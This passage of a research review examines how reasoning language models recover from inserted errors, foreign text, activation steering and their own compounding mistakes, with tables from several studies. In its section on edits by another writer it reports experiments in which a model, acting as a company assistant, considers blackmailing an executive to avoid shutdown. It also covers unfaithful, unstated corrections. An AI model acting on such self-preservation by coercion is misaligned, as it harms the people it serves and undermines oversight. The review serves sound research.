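| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

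The smallest model survived all five wrong steps in 45.6% of runs. If each step had derailed the same share of the remaining runs, only about 10% (0.634⁵) would have survived. Presumably the model finds some problems so easy that it solves them despite any inserted error, and fails on others after the first one.

Some of the smallest model's failures may be unrelated to the inserted faults. To be included in the test, a problem needed one correct answer from each model, and a model that solves a problem half the time can easily produce one. The condition with a correct inserted step is the closest to a control. Continuing from the same point in the reasoning with nothing inserted would be a better control, because it would show how often each model fails without an insertion.

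In another test, the team inserted the change at 30% of a chain and then let a different model continue. The table gives the share of problems solved by the majority measure:

| Model that continued the chain | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
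| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The model that continues the chain affects the score far more than the one that began it. A good beginning from QwQ-32B raised the smallest model's score by only 1.8 points, and a beginning from the smallest model lowered QwQ-32B's score by only 2.2. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on general ability. The results could also mean that QwQ-32B can solve these problems from the question alone and hardly needs the inherited chain. Testing this would require giving each model an empty chain and comparing the scores.

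Recovery also makes the reasoning longer. Relative to the original chain, QwQ-32B wrote 6% more after random characters, 16% more after a wrong step and 167% more after a Wikipedia paragraph. The smallest model wrote 665% more after the Wikipedia paragraph. It isn't clear why a Wikipedia paragraph lengthens the reasoning so much more than a mathematical error, which is harder to recognise.

A single model distorts the averages across models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote at least 330% more in every condition, including 404% more after a correct step, so faults can't be the main reason for the extra length. A wrong step lengthened chains by an average of 58% with this model included and 16% without it.

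### Doubt as the proposed mechanism

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often write something like "Wait" just after an insertion, and they propose that models recover through such expressions of doubt. To measure doubt, they had a language model judge each of the 20 sentences after the insertion. In undisturbed reasoning, it classed 15.3% of sentences as expressing doubt. This share jumped after an insertion, more so after noise or misleading text than after a correct step, and returned to the baseline within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains that later reached the correct answer.

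Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten text had a doubt score of 0.068, and the model's continuation scored 0.076, about half the baseline. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less after it, while the other two wrote more than three times as much as originally. The proposed explanation is that the paraphrase removes hesitations and self-corrections, so the model continues in the same assured style, checks less and stops too early.

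That is plausible, but apart from its style, the paraphrase also differed from the other changes in replacing the whole chain so far, not just the last step. GPT-5.1 judged 7% of a sample of the mathematics paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones not to be equivalent to the original, so some of the lost accuracy may come from lost content. The paraphrasing model was also instructed to leave out the final answer if the chain already contained one, so the paraphrase of a chain cut late could lack the answer the model needed.

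The doubt scores are inexact. In a test on 400 sentences, the classifier flagged 12% of those that expressed no doubt. If it did the same in ordinary reasoning, most of the 0.153 baseline would be false alarms. Two of the ten largest groups of "doubtful" sentences were ordinary mathematics, such as a remark about greatest common divisors. The jump after an insertion is probably real, since phrases such as "Wait, no" dominate the largest groups. But the difference between 0.153 and 0.076 could be partly because the classifier makes fewer false alarms on polished prose.

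A more direct test is to add doubt and see what happens. On the logic problems, the team appended "Wait" to the altered chain before the model continued. The gains in majority recovery, in percentage points averaged across models, were:

| Change to the chain | Cut at 10% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of an unrelated chain | 20.51 | 8.00 | 6.68 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 3.23 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
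| Paraphrase | 3.03 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Random characters | 2.18 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| False fact | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Wrong step | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Correct step | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

The experimenters chose where to add "Wait", so the gain of 20.5 points is good evidence that the word can cause recovery. However, it did so mainly where the model was about to follow a different train of thought. "Wait" may simply mark a break, in which case a neutral phrase such as "Now, back to the problem" might work as well or better.

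After wrong steps and false facts, the faults that doubt ought to correct, adding "Wait" raised accuracy by about one point or less. This is partly because there was little to gain. After a single wrong step at 30% of the chain, the nine models still averaged about 94% accuracy, and "Wait" recovered 0.6 of the roughly 6 remaining points. The small gain after a paraphrase is harder to explain by the proposed mechanism. If missing doubt were the main cause of the loss, one would expect restoring it to help more, although a single word may not be enough to make the models check their reasoning again.

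### When models do not recover

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much worse recovery. They inserted unhelpful text at the start of the model's thinking, before it had written anything of its own. The text was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or faulty reasoning about the right question. In one example of an altered question, the original asks for the value of a polynomial at 8, but the inserted reasoning works out a value at 6.

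The R1-Distill models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the largest could identify an irrelevant chain of reasoning almost perfectly when asked to judge it. But when the same kind of text was inserted into their own thinking, they tended to continue it. All four kinds of inserted text reduced accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. This may be partly because a complete chain about another question already ends in an answer, such as "C, sugar" in a passage about photosynthesis, which leaves the model little to do except close its thinking and report that answer.

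Surprisingly, when the insertion was shorter, only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 times as high as the 70-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in two other model families. Larger models were apparently better at continuing the text in front of them, even when they should have dropped it.

The team read 30 successes and 30 failures of the largest model after these short insertions. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its thinking that it was working on the wrong question. In another nine, it returned to the right question only in its final response, and in five it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, it stayed on the irrelevant topic. The model reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked a detail of the irrelevant problem without detecting that it was the wrong problem.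 **Expressing doubt is therefore not enough for recovery** when the doubt is only about details of the wrong problem.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" partly helped here too. After faulty reasoning or a complete chain about the altered question, it raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. An instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

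These results are compatible with those of von Recum and colleagues, whose models had at least the first tenth of their own correct chain to return to. In that study, "Wait" helped most after the opening of an unrelated chain was inserted, and it helped three times as much when the insertion came 10% of the way through the chain as when it came 90% of the way through. This suggests that an unrelated thought is most disruptive when little relevant reasoning comes before it. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, no relevant reasoning came before the insertion, which was often much longer.

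A model can also recover from faults that it is poor at identifying. In a separate test by von Recum and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B located the first error in only 17.5% of logical deduction chains. Yet it solved 94.2% of the logic problems after a wrong step. The two sets of problems differ, but the gap is large, and a model that works the problem out again doesn't need to know where the error was.

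### When the insertion is correct

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested a case in which the model should accept the inserted text. They altered mathematics and programming problems, let a model reason about the altered version, and then inserted an update that restored the original condition. For example, one update to a programming problem corrected the judges' scores to start at 1 instead of 0. The researchers had told the models in a system prompt to expect such updates.

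The two-digit problem shows why this is a different test. Suppose the model has found that N is 64 when the sentence "the difference is 20, not 12" appears in its reasoning. If someone planted the sentence as an error, the model should doubt it and keep 64. If it is a real update from the user, the equation becomes 8N = 520, and the model has to give up a correct calculation and answer 65, which the same doubt would prevent.

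Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates were inserted late in the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt about the update and then continued with the original numbers. For updates inserted at 30% of the chain, GPT-5 attributed roughly 80% of the errors to this doubt. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the main models, showed very little of it.

The 80% covers only failed runs. Without knowing how often successful runs contained the same kind of doubt, we can't tell how much harm it did. A further experiment gives better evidence. The team added a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that the user had verified the update and that the reasoning needed to change. This removed the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on AIME and programming. The doubt therefore probably caused some of the failures, although the added sentences also gave the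 model a next step.

The effect of timing is the reverse of what von Recum and colleagues found, and the design explains why. A late fault in a finished argument leaves nearly all the work usable, but a late update invalidates more of it. The three designs differ in several other ways:

| | Fault in the model's own chain | Foreign text at the start | Update to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning by the model | Correct, at least about 10% of a chain | None | Correct for the question as first stated |
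| Length of the insertion | Usually one step | From a tenth of a chain to a whole one | One new condition |
| Question | Unchanged and already solved by the model | Unchanged | Changed |
| What the model should do | Ignore or correct the insertion | Drop the insertion and begin properly | Accept the insertion and revise its own work |
| Result | Recovery close to the maximum for most models | Accuracy down by as much as 92% | Accuracy down by up to 60% |

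Models reliably recover from faults in their reasoning when the fault is short, the question is of a familiar kind and the earlier reasoning points to the right answer, but not in every case.

Wu and colleagues also ended the models' thinking early and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning already done, but on hard problems the models often continued reasoning in the answer, making it up to ten times as long as usual. Asking for an immediate answer is the simplest way to check whether a model had settled its answer before a disruption, but a correct answer may contain much new reasoning. Requiring a fixed answer format shortened the answers in mathematics, but in programming the models kept reasoning in code comments.

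### Recovering without naming the error

After a wrong step, a model can point out the error, for example by writing "Wait, that's wrong", or reach the correct answer without comment. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a recovery faithful if the model identifies the error and unfaithful if no text explains how it arrived at the right value.

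They took correct solutions to school-level word problems, changed one number in a calculation, and let the same model continue. In one condition they increased the number by 1, in the other by 101. On MultiArith, the simplest of their four sets of problems, the rates of recovery were:

| Model | Error of 1, faithful | Error of 1, unfaithful | Error of 101, faithful | Error of 101, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
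| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 5.3% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.9% | 62.5% | 3.1% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.6% | 39.0% | 17.6% | 74.1% |

All three models recovered more often from the large error, which is easier to notice. GPT-4 usually gave some written sign of the correction, while Claude 3 Opus hardly ever did. These models predate the current generation of reasoning models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the distinction is still useful because it shows that a model can recover without expressing any doubt.

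The figures for faithful recovery include more cases than the definition suggests. Yee and colleagues also counted a recovery as faithful if the model silently redid the calculation or wrote the correct value directly after the wrong one. The model named the error in only some of the recoveries they counted as faithful.

GPT-4's recovery also depended on where the correct value could still be found. The model recovered from 95% to 99% of errors in copying a number, since the right number was still in the question or an earlier step. It recovered from 74% to 79% of errors in a fresh calculation, but from only 26% to 54% of those that appeared twice. In one example of a repeated error, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha, so the total is $400. After the experimenters changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123 in two places, the solution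 put Daisy's at $173. The final sum used the correct $125 for Samantha, without mentioning the correction, but kept the incorrect $173 for Daisy and came to $398.

Visible damage elsewhere in the text could make recovery more likely. Replacing ten letters or other non-numerical characters before the error raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate from between 62% and 70% to at least 98.5%, and almost all of these recoveries came without comment. Perhaps the garbled text led the model to rely more on the question. Asking the model to notice and fix mistakes affected its recovery rate less but made it more likely to mention the error.

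Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recovery have distinct mechanisms because the same change could raise the rate of one and lower the rate of the other. But a single mechanism could also produce this pattern, since a model might correct all errors by the same process and vary only in how often it comments on them. They also say that the two rates always moved in opposite directions, but both rose for Llama 3 70B when the error was larger.

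### Edits by another writer

In most of these experiments, someone other than the model wrote the fault. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that such edits can mislead researchers. They call an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write it at that point, and on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it. The model may ignore or correct an off-policy sentence because it looks out of place. An experimenter could then conclude that the reasoning text as a whole has little influence, when this is true only of the inserted sentence.

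The alternative is to insert a doubtful sentence by resampling: the experimenter cuts off the chain of thought, samples many next sentences from the model, and keeps one that expresses doubt. That sentence has the intended meaning but still comes from the model's own distribution in that context.

Macar and colleagues compared the two methods in scenarios where a model, acting as a company's assistant, considers blackmailing an executive to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as ethical concerns or doubts. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models or taken from the same model's other runs barely changed how often the final response contained blackmail. Resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model continued as if the inserted sentence were not there after 11.4% of the resampled sentences, compared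 with 24.5% to 27.6% of the others.

Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones, so the effect probably depends on how well a sentence fits its place in the argument, not on who wrote it. A generic "Actually, I'm not sure about this" gives the model little to respond to, while a doubt sampled in context is more likely to concern the model's current plan. Whether models recognise their own text is a separate question.

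The high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found may partly reflect their use of off-policy text, which the tested model didn't write itself. They inserted random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs and wrong steps from another model. The R1-Distill model in the example wrote "Wait" even after a correct step, perhaps because the step didn't read like its own continuation. Faults that fit the surrounding text better might be harder to catch, especially the model's own errors, which fit best.

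Resampling also offers a way to test whether doubt causes recovery. Simply deleting "Wait" isn't enough, because the model may write it again two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until an idea stays out of the rest of the chain, and count the number of rounds as its resilience. They then compare outcomes with and without the idea:

`importance = D_KL( p(outcome | idea absent from here on) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present) )`

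D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the blackmail scenarios, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that stated a plan were harder to remove and more important. A sentence can therefore sound like the reason for a decision while having almost no effect on it, and the same could be true of "Wait".

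Researchers could apply the method to a planted fault by comparing how often a model recovers when it can express doubt with how often it recovers when every expression of doubt has been removed by resampling. However, the chains in which doubt never returns may be the ones in which the model had already avoided the fault, so they could show a high recovery rate even if doubt normally helps. Blocking expressions of doubt in every run would avoid this selection effect but make the model's text less natural.

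Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how a fault that fits its context can escape correction. They gave a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model multiple-choice questions along with a professor's hint that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the beginning of that chain, cut off at different points, and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The bias was spread over many steps that were each reasonable on their own, so no single sentence stood out as doubtful. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

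## Recovery while an internal disturbance continues

A false step planted in a chain of thought stays in one place, and a model that gets past it can carry on undisturbed. Activation steering is a disturbance that doesn't stop. At every token the model generates, the experimenter adds the same list of numbers to its activations in one layer:

`h_t → h_t + b · v`

Here h_t is the state at the current token, v is a fixed direction, and b sets the strength. Suppose states have only two numbers, v is (0, 1), and b is 4. A state of (3, 1) then becomes (3, 5). If the model changes course and its next state would have been (3, 0), that state becomes (3, 4), because the same amount is added whatever the model writes.

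Researchers often compute the direction as the average difference between a model's activations on contrasting examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) warns that such a direction may work on some inputs but fail or have the opposite effect on others. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) explains that this is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature, called a latent, has its own direction, and researchers label the latent by the kind of text that activates it.

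In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described an early case of a model objecting to its own text while its activations were being altered. When they held a latent related to hatred and slurs at 20 times its highest normal activation, Claude 3 Sonnet condemned itself for writing racist text but kept returning to it.

### How often a steered model restarts

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate an average, and used latents to steer the answers towards unrelated topics. They excluded latents that were already active in a normal answer to the question. They also excluded abstract latents, because a model can hardly notice that it has drifted towards something vague. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split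 each response wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored every attempt for relevance. The researchers tuned the steering strength for each latent so that first attempts would average about 30 points out of 100, compared with about 91 for unsteered answers.

In the paper's main example, the question is how to calculate probability, and the latent stands for lists of human body positions. Llama-3.3-70B first wrote that the method depends on body position. For standing, its instructions were to lean forward with closed eyes and count how often you feel a "zap". After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised that these methods were not real, and started again with probability as a branch of mathematics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second attempt contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light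 bends, so the steering still had some influence.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%, so about half of the restarts helped. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since Llama-3.3-70B also restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 responses when the directions were computed from Wikipedia article titles.

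Even in the best model, more than 96% of steered responses showed no recovery of this kind. Recovery also requires moderate steering, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering produces repetitive text that the model can't recover from.

It isn't clear why only one model restarted often. Size is the obvious explanation, but the experimenters also steered Llama-3.3-70B earlier, about 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the other models. They chose that layer because it gave better results, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers in which to correct the disturbance. Hodgeson (2026) calls the evidence for an effect of size preliminary in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an article from AE Studio, where most of the team works.

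These figures also count only corrections that the model puts into words. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge that would recognise a gradual return to the topic, but its scores were unreliable. It gave its highest-rated examples an average of 8.2 out of 10, while a human gave them 3.3. Unstated correction therefore remains unmeasured, and tuning the steering strength tends to hide it. If later layers cancel part of the steering, much as they compensated for lost components in the experiments of McGrath and colleagues, first attempts score higher, and the experimenters then increase the strength until the average is back at 30.

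### Restarting without any steering

None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so restarting is not just a habit that these questions bring out. But the unsteered answers were good, so there was nothing to correct. A steered model might restart because its activations are disturbed, or because it is responding to the off-topic text about body positions that it has already written. The unsteered trials can't separate these explanations because they had neither the disturbance nor the off-topic text.

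To separate the effect of the text from that of the steering, McKenzie and colleagues kept the text and removed the steering. They took steered responses in which Llama-3.3-70B had later corrected itself and prefilled a fresh response with the off-topic opening. The model then continued normally, with only the words carried over from the steered run, as after a cache reset.

| Length of the off-topic text | Runs | Restarted |
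|---|---|---|
| 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% |
| 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
| 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |

About 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When the team used the same questions without a prefill and steered the model throughout its response, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of responses, and about half of those restarts helped.

The off-topic text is thus enough to trigger a restart, and no monitoring of internal states is needed to explain one. But when steering is on, the model might also respond partly to the disturbance itself. One could test this by steering the model while supplying a good, on-topic answer, and counting how often it restarts before writing anything off-topic. If it did so more often than an unsteered model given the same text, the text alone couldn't explain the difference.

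Even if steering had no effect on the model's ability to notice a fault, two differences between the conditions could also have made the restart rate higher without steering. Every prefilled run began off-topic, whereas some steered responses may have stayed on topic and had nothing to correct. The prefills came from responses that the model had gone on to correct, so their faults may have been unusually easy to recognise.

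Steering may well have such an effect, though. An unsteered model would almost never begin an explanation of probability with body positions, so the prefill is strongly off-policy. Steering towards body positions makes the same words likely. If models tend to question text they would not have written, as Macar and colleagues' work suggests, then steering both causes the error and makes the model less likely to question it.

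The success rates are easier to explain, because an unsteered model only has to answer an ordinary question after it restarts, while a steered model has to answer it under the same steering that derailed its first attempt. Even without steering, the model announced a correction in at most 13.5% of runs, so off-topic text does not reliably trigger one.

Research on whether models can report their own internal states runs into a similar problem. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed injected concepts about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these cases as interference with their activations, even when instructed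 to distinguish such interference from the effects of the prompt. Noticing that something is unusual is simpler than knowing that someone has changed one's activations, and it would be enough to produce the restarts.

### Staying on topic under steering

Reading off-topic text can explain why a model restarts, but not why the new attempt stays on topic while the steering continues. Perhaps the model's own recent words keep the new attempt on topic. Once the model has written two sentences about counting outcomes, a third becomes more likely despite the steering.

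To test this, the team took 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted and improved. For each one they had the unsteered model write an on-topic passage as long as the text after the correction, then turned the steering on and let the model continue from that passage. They compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text (using a different scoring method, so the numbers don't match the earlier scores):

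| Steered text | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Written with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Written after an on-topic prefix of matched length | 30.4 |
| Written after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic prefix raised the score by about 22 points, so recent text helps a model withstand steering. The natural text after a correction scored about 46 points above the baseline, 2.1 times the gain from the prefix. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the quality after a correction. They suggest that the rest may come from the corrective wording being a stronger context than ordinary on-topic text, from other mechanisms in the network that correcting activates, or from the model using the disturbance as information about what to suppress.

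The test counts against the idea that any on-topic text of the right length would work as well. But the text in the two conditions differs in content as well as source. A model that has corrected itself also has its failed attempt and the restart phrase in context. In the probability example, these include a plain statement that the body-position methods are not real, which a clean explanation of probability lacks. The extra 24 points could therefore come from reading more useful text, without any special internal resistance.

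Selection may matter even more. The team included a correction only if it had improved the answer, but included continuations from the on-topic prefix whether or not they succeeded. If half of all steered continuations scored 55 and the other half scored 5, regardless of what came before them, continuations from the prefix would average 30, while a set chosen for its successes would average 55. These averages nearly match the reported scores, even though in this example correcting has no effect on what follows.

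The real selection effect is probably smaller than that, since a correction could count as an improvement without being very good. But about half of the restarts in the main experiment failed to improve the answer, so leaving out the failures could make a large difference. While selection remains a possible explanation, the results don't establish McKenzie and colleagues' claim that, even on the least favourable reading, correcting produces a more effective context than on-topic text of the same length.

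A fairer test would include every restart, successful or not. The experimenters could cut each response just after the restart phrase, sample several new continuations under steering, and score all of them. They could repeat this with the failed attempt removed, and then with the restart phrase removed, to measure how much each contributes to recovery.

### Latents that contribute to restarting

The team also looked for parts of the network involved in restarting. They shuffled unsteered answers to the 38 questions so that each appeared under the wrong question, and found 26 latents whose activation differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. When they set all 26 to zero during steering, the restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5% and the successful correction rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. Removing random latents with similar activity slightly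 raised the restart rate, to 7.9%, so the drop wasn't just a result of disabling 26 active latents.

This is good evidence that the 26 latents contribute to restarts, but not that they monitor the model's internal states. The experimenters found the latents by comparing texts written without steering, so they may simply respond to a mismatch between the question and the answer. They were also 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages before a correction as in ordinary answers, but this fits either explanation because those passages contain both the disturbance and the off-topic text.

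Eight of the 26 were more active, on average, when the answer matched the question, so not all of them detect off-topic text. Others have labels that refer to hesitation or uncertainty, and removing them might make the model less likely to write "Wait" without making it less likely to detect the problem. Since only explicit corrections count, a return to the topic without comment would look like a failure to recover.

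A follow-up on 20 new questions was too small to show what the different latents do. Successful corrections fell from 5.0% to 3.3% when the team removed only the latents that were more active on mismatched answers, to 2.9% when they removed only the others, and to 3.8% when they removed both groups. Each condition had about 240 responses, so the counts were 12 without any removal and 8, 7 and 9 with it. Hodgeson notes that 73% of the resistance remained after the removal in the main experiment, so much of the process must happen outside these latents.

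### Prompting and training models to restart

A single sentence in the prompt had a much larger effect than removing the latents. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, its restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Successful corrections rose from 3.8% to 14.8% of all responses. The share of restarts that helped barely changed, from 51% to 47%, so the instruction made the model restart more often but no more effectively. (This was the most effective of six instructions, which may make the gain look slightly larger than it would in a new test.)

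In Yang, Lee and colleagues' experiments on unhelpful thoughts, telling models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. The instruction here may be easier to follow because it names the specific fault. The models may also recognise body positions in an answer about probability as a mistake more easily than coherent reasoning about the wrong question.

Finally, the team finetuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on artificial corrections written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions drifts to Roman aqueducts, followed by an admission of the mistake and an explanation of common denominators. Training applied only to the text from the admission onwards, so that the model would learn to correct itself but not to wander off. The researchers mixed these examples with normal answers in proportions from 10% to 90%, and adjusted the steering strength for each finetuned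 model to keep first attempts equally difficult.

The model restarted more often when its training data contained more corrections, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The additional restarts still produced more successful corrections, which rose from 0.4% to 18.3% of all responses, according to McKenzie and colleagues' project page.

The success rate may have stayed flat because the model learned the form of a correction, including the "Wait", without getting better at correcting. Such phrases can be poor evidence of effective checking, as with the expressions of doubt that follow inserted faults. But the steering may also limit how good a second attempt can be. The prefilling control gives some support to this second explanation, because nearly all of the larger model's restarts succeeded once the steering was gone. The model also had no practice in working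 against steering, because none of the finetuning took place under it. Turning the steering off when the finetuned model restarts would help to decide between the two explanations. If its success rate then rose sharply, the model could correct itself and the steering was preventing it.

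## When a model's own errors build up and when they fade

In most of the experiments so far, someone other than the model introduced the fault. In ordinary use, models also make their own mistakes, and each wrong token stays in the context while the model writes the rest. Some researchers argue that such errors must accumulate until a long answer is almost certainly wrong, while others have found that models tend to recover. The outcome depends on how often a model undoes an error and whether the errors already in its context make further ones more likely.

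### Learning from human text, continuing from one's own

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of texts that people have written. At each position it receives the human-written words up to that point, even if it would have written something else itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It minimises the loss

`loss = − Σ_t log p(x_t | prompt, human-written x_1 ... x_(t−1))`

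When a model generates text, it continues from its own words instead of human-written ones. It may write that a train left at 9 and arrived at 11, "so the trip took three hours", and then have to continue from an error that few writers would have left in. A model trained only to continue human-written text may do worse when continuing its own, and each mistake may take the text further from anything in the training data. This suspected weakness is called exposure bias.

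Imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, has the same problem. Recordings of a good driver contain hardly any cars heading for a ditch, so the program gets no practice at steering away from one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound as a result, with a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps T:

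`extra cost ≤ ε · T²`

Here ε is the chance of a mistake at each step in situations the expert would have reached. A run of T steps contains about ε·T mistakes, and each can spoil up to T steps.

The remedy in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) is a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner got into, and the learner trains on those as well. It did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. If the learner can recover, so that one mistake costs at most u steps, the total grows only linearly:

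`extra cost ≤ u · ε · T`

With ε = 0.001 and no recovery, a run of 100 steps contains about 5 wrong steps on average, and a run of 200 contains about 19. If a mistake lasts five steps on average, those averages fall to about 0.5 and 1. The quadratic bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that any particular language model comes close to it.

### The argument that long answers must fail

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, of New York University and at the time also of Meta, has made a stronger claim since at least 2023. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

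`P(correct) = (1 − e)^n`

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being an error, a 500-token answer has about a 0.7% chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix this. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%.

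The same formula has a more hopeful side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the length at which a model still succeeds half the time:

`H = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e)`

A model that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point in single-step accuracy therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long.

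According to Miranda, the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever undone. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and he still stated it as a condition when he repeated the argument in 2025 (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*).

Independence actually matters least. Let e_t be the chance that token t takes the answer outside the correct set, given that all earlier tokens stayed inside. The rules of probability then give, without any further assumption,

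`P(correct) = (1 − e_1) · (1 − e_2) · ... · (1 − e_n)`

The chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length only if the risk of error stays high from token to token. In most text it probably doesn't. If 20 tokens in a 500-token answer are real decisions with a 1% risk each, and the rest only spell out what follows from them, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

The assumption about undoing errors is more important, and it depends on what "outside the set of correct answers" means. Strictly, an answer is outside the set only if no continuation could make it correct. A model that writes "17 + 25 = 32" in its chain of thought is still in the set, because it can add "no, 42". This makes errors permanent by definition, but e must then exclude any error the model could still correct. A value of 1% would be extremely high for such irreparable errors, though it looks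 modest for slips in general. If e includes every slip, the formula gives the chance of a flawless text, which is usually much lower than the chance of a correct answer.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model to reason in chunks, and it solved 49% of a set of competition problems, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens. If irreparable errors occurred at a constant rate and caused all the failures, there would be about one per 50,000 tokens. This estimate is rough, because the average hides large differences between problems and some problems may have been too hard for the model. But a rate near 1% is impossible, since the chance of writing 36,000 tokens without an irreparable error would then be 0.99^36,000, which is practically zero.

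LeCun has a reason to expect little recovery. When Fridman asked him on the Lex Fridman Podcast whether the truth might exert a kind of gravitational pull, he answered that training can cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts, and that a model may produce nonsense outside it. The same could happen when the context contains the model's own unusual mistakes. One participant in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text can lie outside the training distribution and still be coherent and true. Researchers have to measure how often models recover from such contexts.

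### What recovery changes

Suppose a model is either on track or in error. At each step, it goes from on track to in error with probability e, and returns with probability r. If s_t is the probability of being in error at step t, then

`s_(t+1) = s_t · (1 − r) + (1 − s_t) · e`

In the long run, as many runs enter the error state as leave it, so s·r = (1 − s)·e, and the share of steps in error settles at

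`s = e / (e + r)`

Miranda proposes a chain of this kind as the alternative to LeCun's formula. For e = 0.01, it gives:

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Average length of an error | Share of steps in error, long run | On track at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 90.9% | 9.5% |
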